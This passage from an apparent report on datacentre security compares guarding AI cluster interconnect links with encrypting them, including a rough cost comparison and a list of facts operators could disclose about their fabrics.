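When the fabric stays inside one locked rack, the door and guards that the operator needs anyway also protect the links at little extra cost. A few neighbouring racks can share a cage. NVIDIA's DSX POD, a factory-wired unit of seven Vera Rubin racks, suggests that manufacturers could also deliver a larger fabric in one enclosure, although the buyer would have to inspect wiring it did not install.

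A whole hall can work too if the developer owns it and admits only vetted staff. Guards may cost less than encryption there. At $3 per GPU-hour, a 3% slowdown costs about $450,000 a year on 576 GPUs. An extra guard post, staffed around the clock by five people at $100,000 each, costs $500,000. In a hall with 70 of these 576-GPU domains, the slowdown would cost about $32 million a year, while a few more guards might be enough for all of them. If hardware can encrypt with almost no slowdown, guards lose this cost advantage.

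Physical protection is more complicated when a link passes through a space with different people or rules, such as a corridor, a shared cable route or another company's hall. Without encryption, the operator has to guard and inspect that route solely to keep the link's data secret. A renter who does not trust the provider's staff has the same problem even with cables inside the rack.

Outsiders cannot locate this boundary for most clusters because operators publish too little about their fabrics. They would need to know:

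- how many racks each scale-up domain spans, and whether any link leaves the locked area;
- who can enter that area, and how often staff open the racks or handle the links between them;
- whether encryption is on, whether it also detects changes, and whether the switches can decrypt the data;
- who can change the partitions or the optical switches.

A map of the cable routes would help an attacker, so an operator should show it only to auditors and perhaps to large customers. Most of the other answers are safer to publish. For example, Google could say whether it encrypts ICI without revealing where its fibres run.
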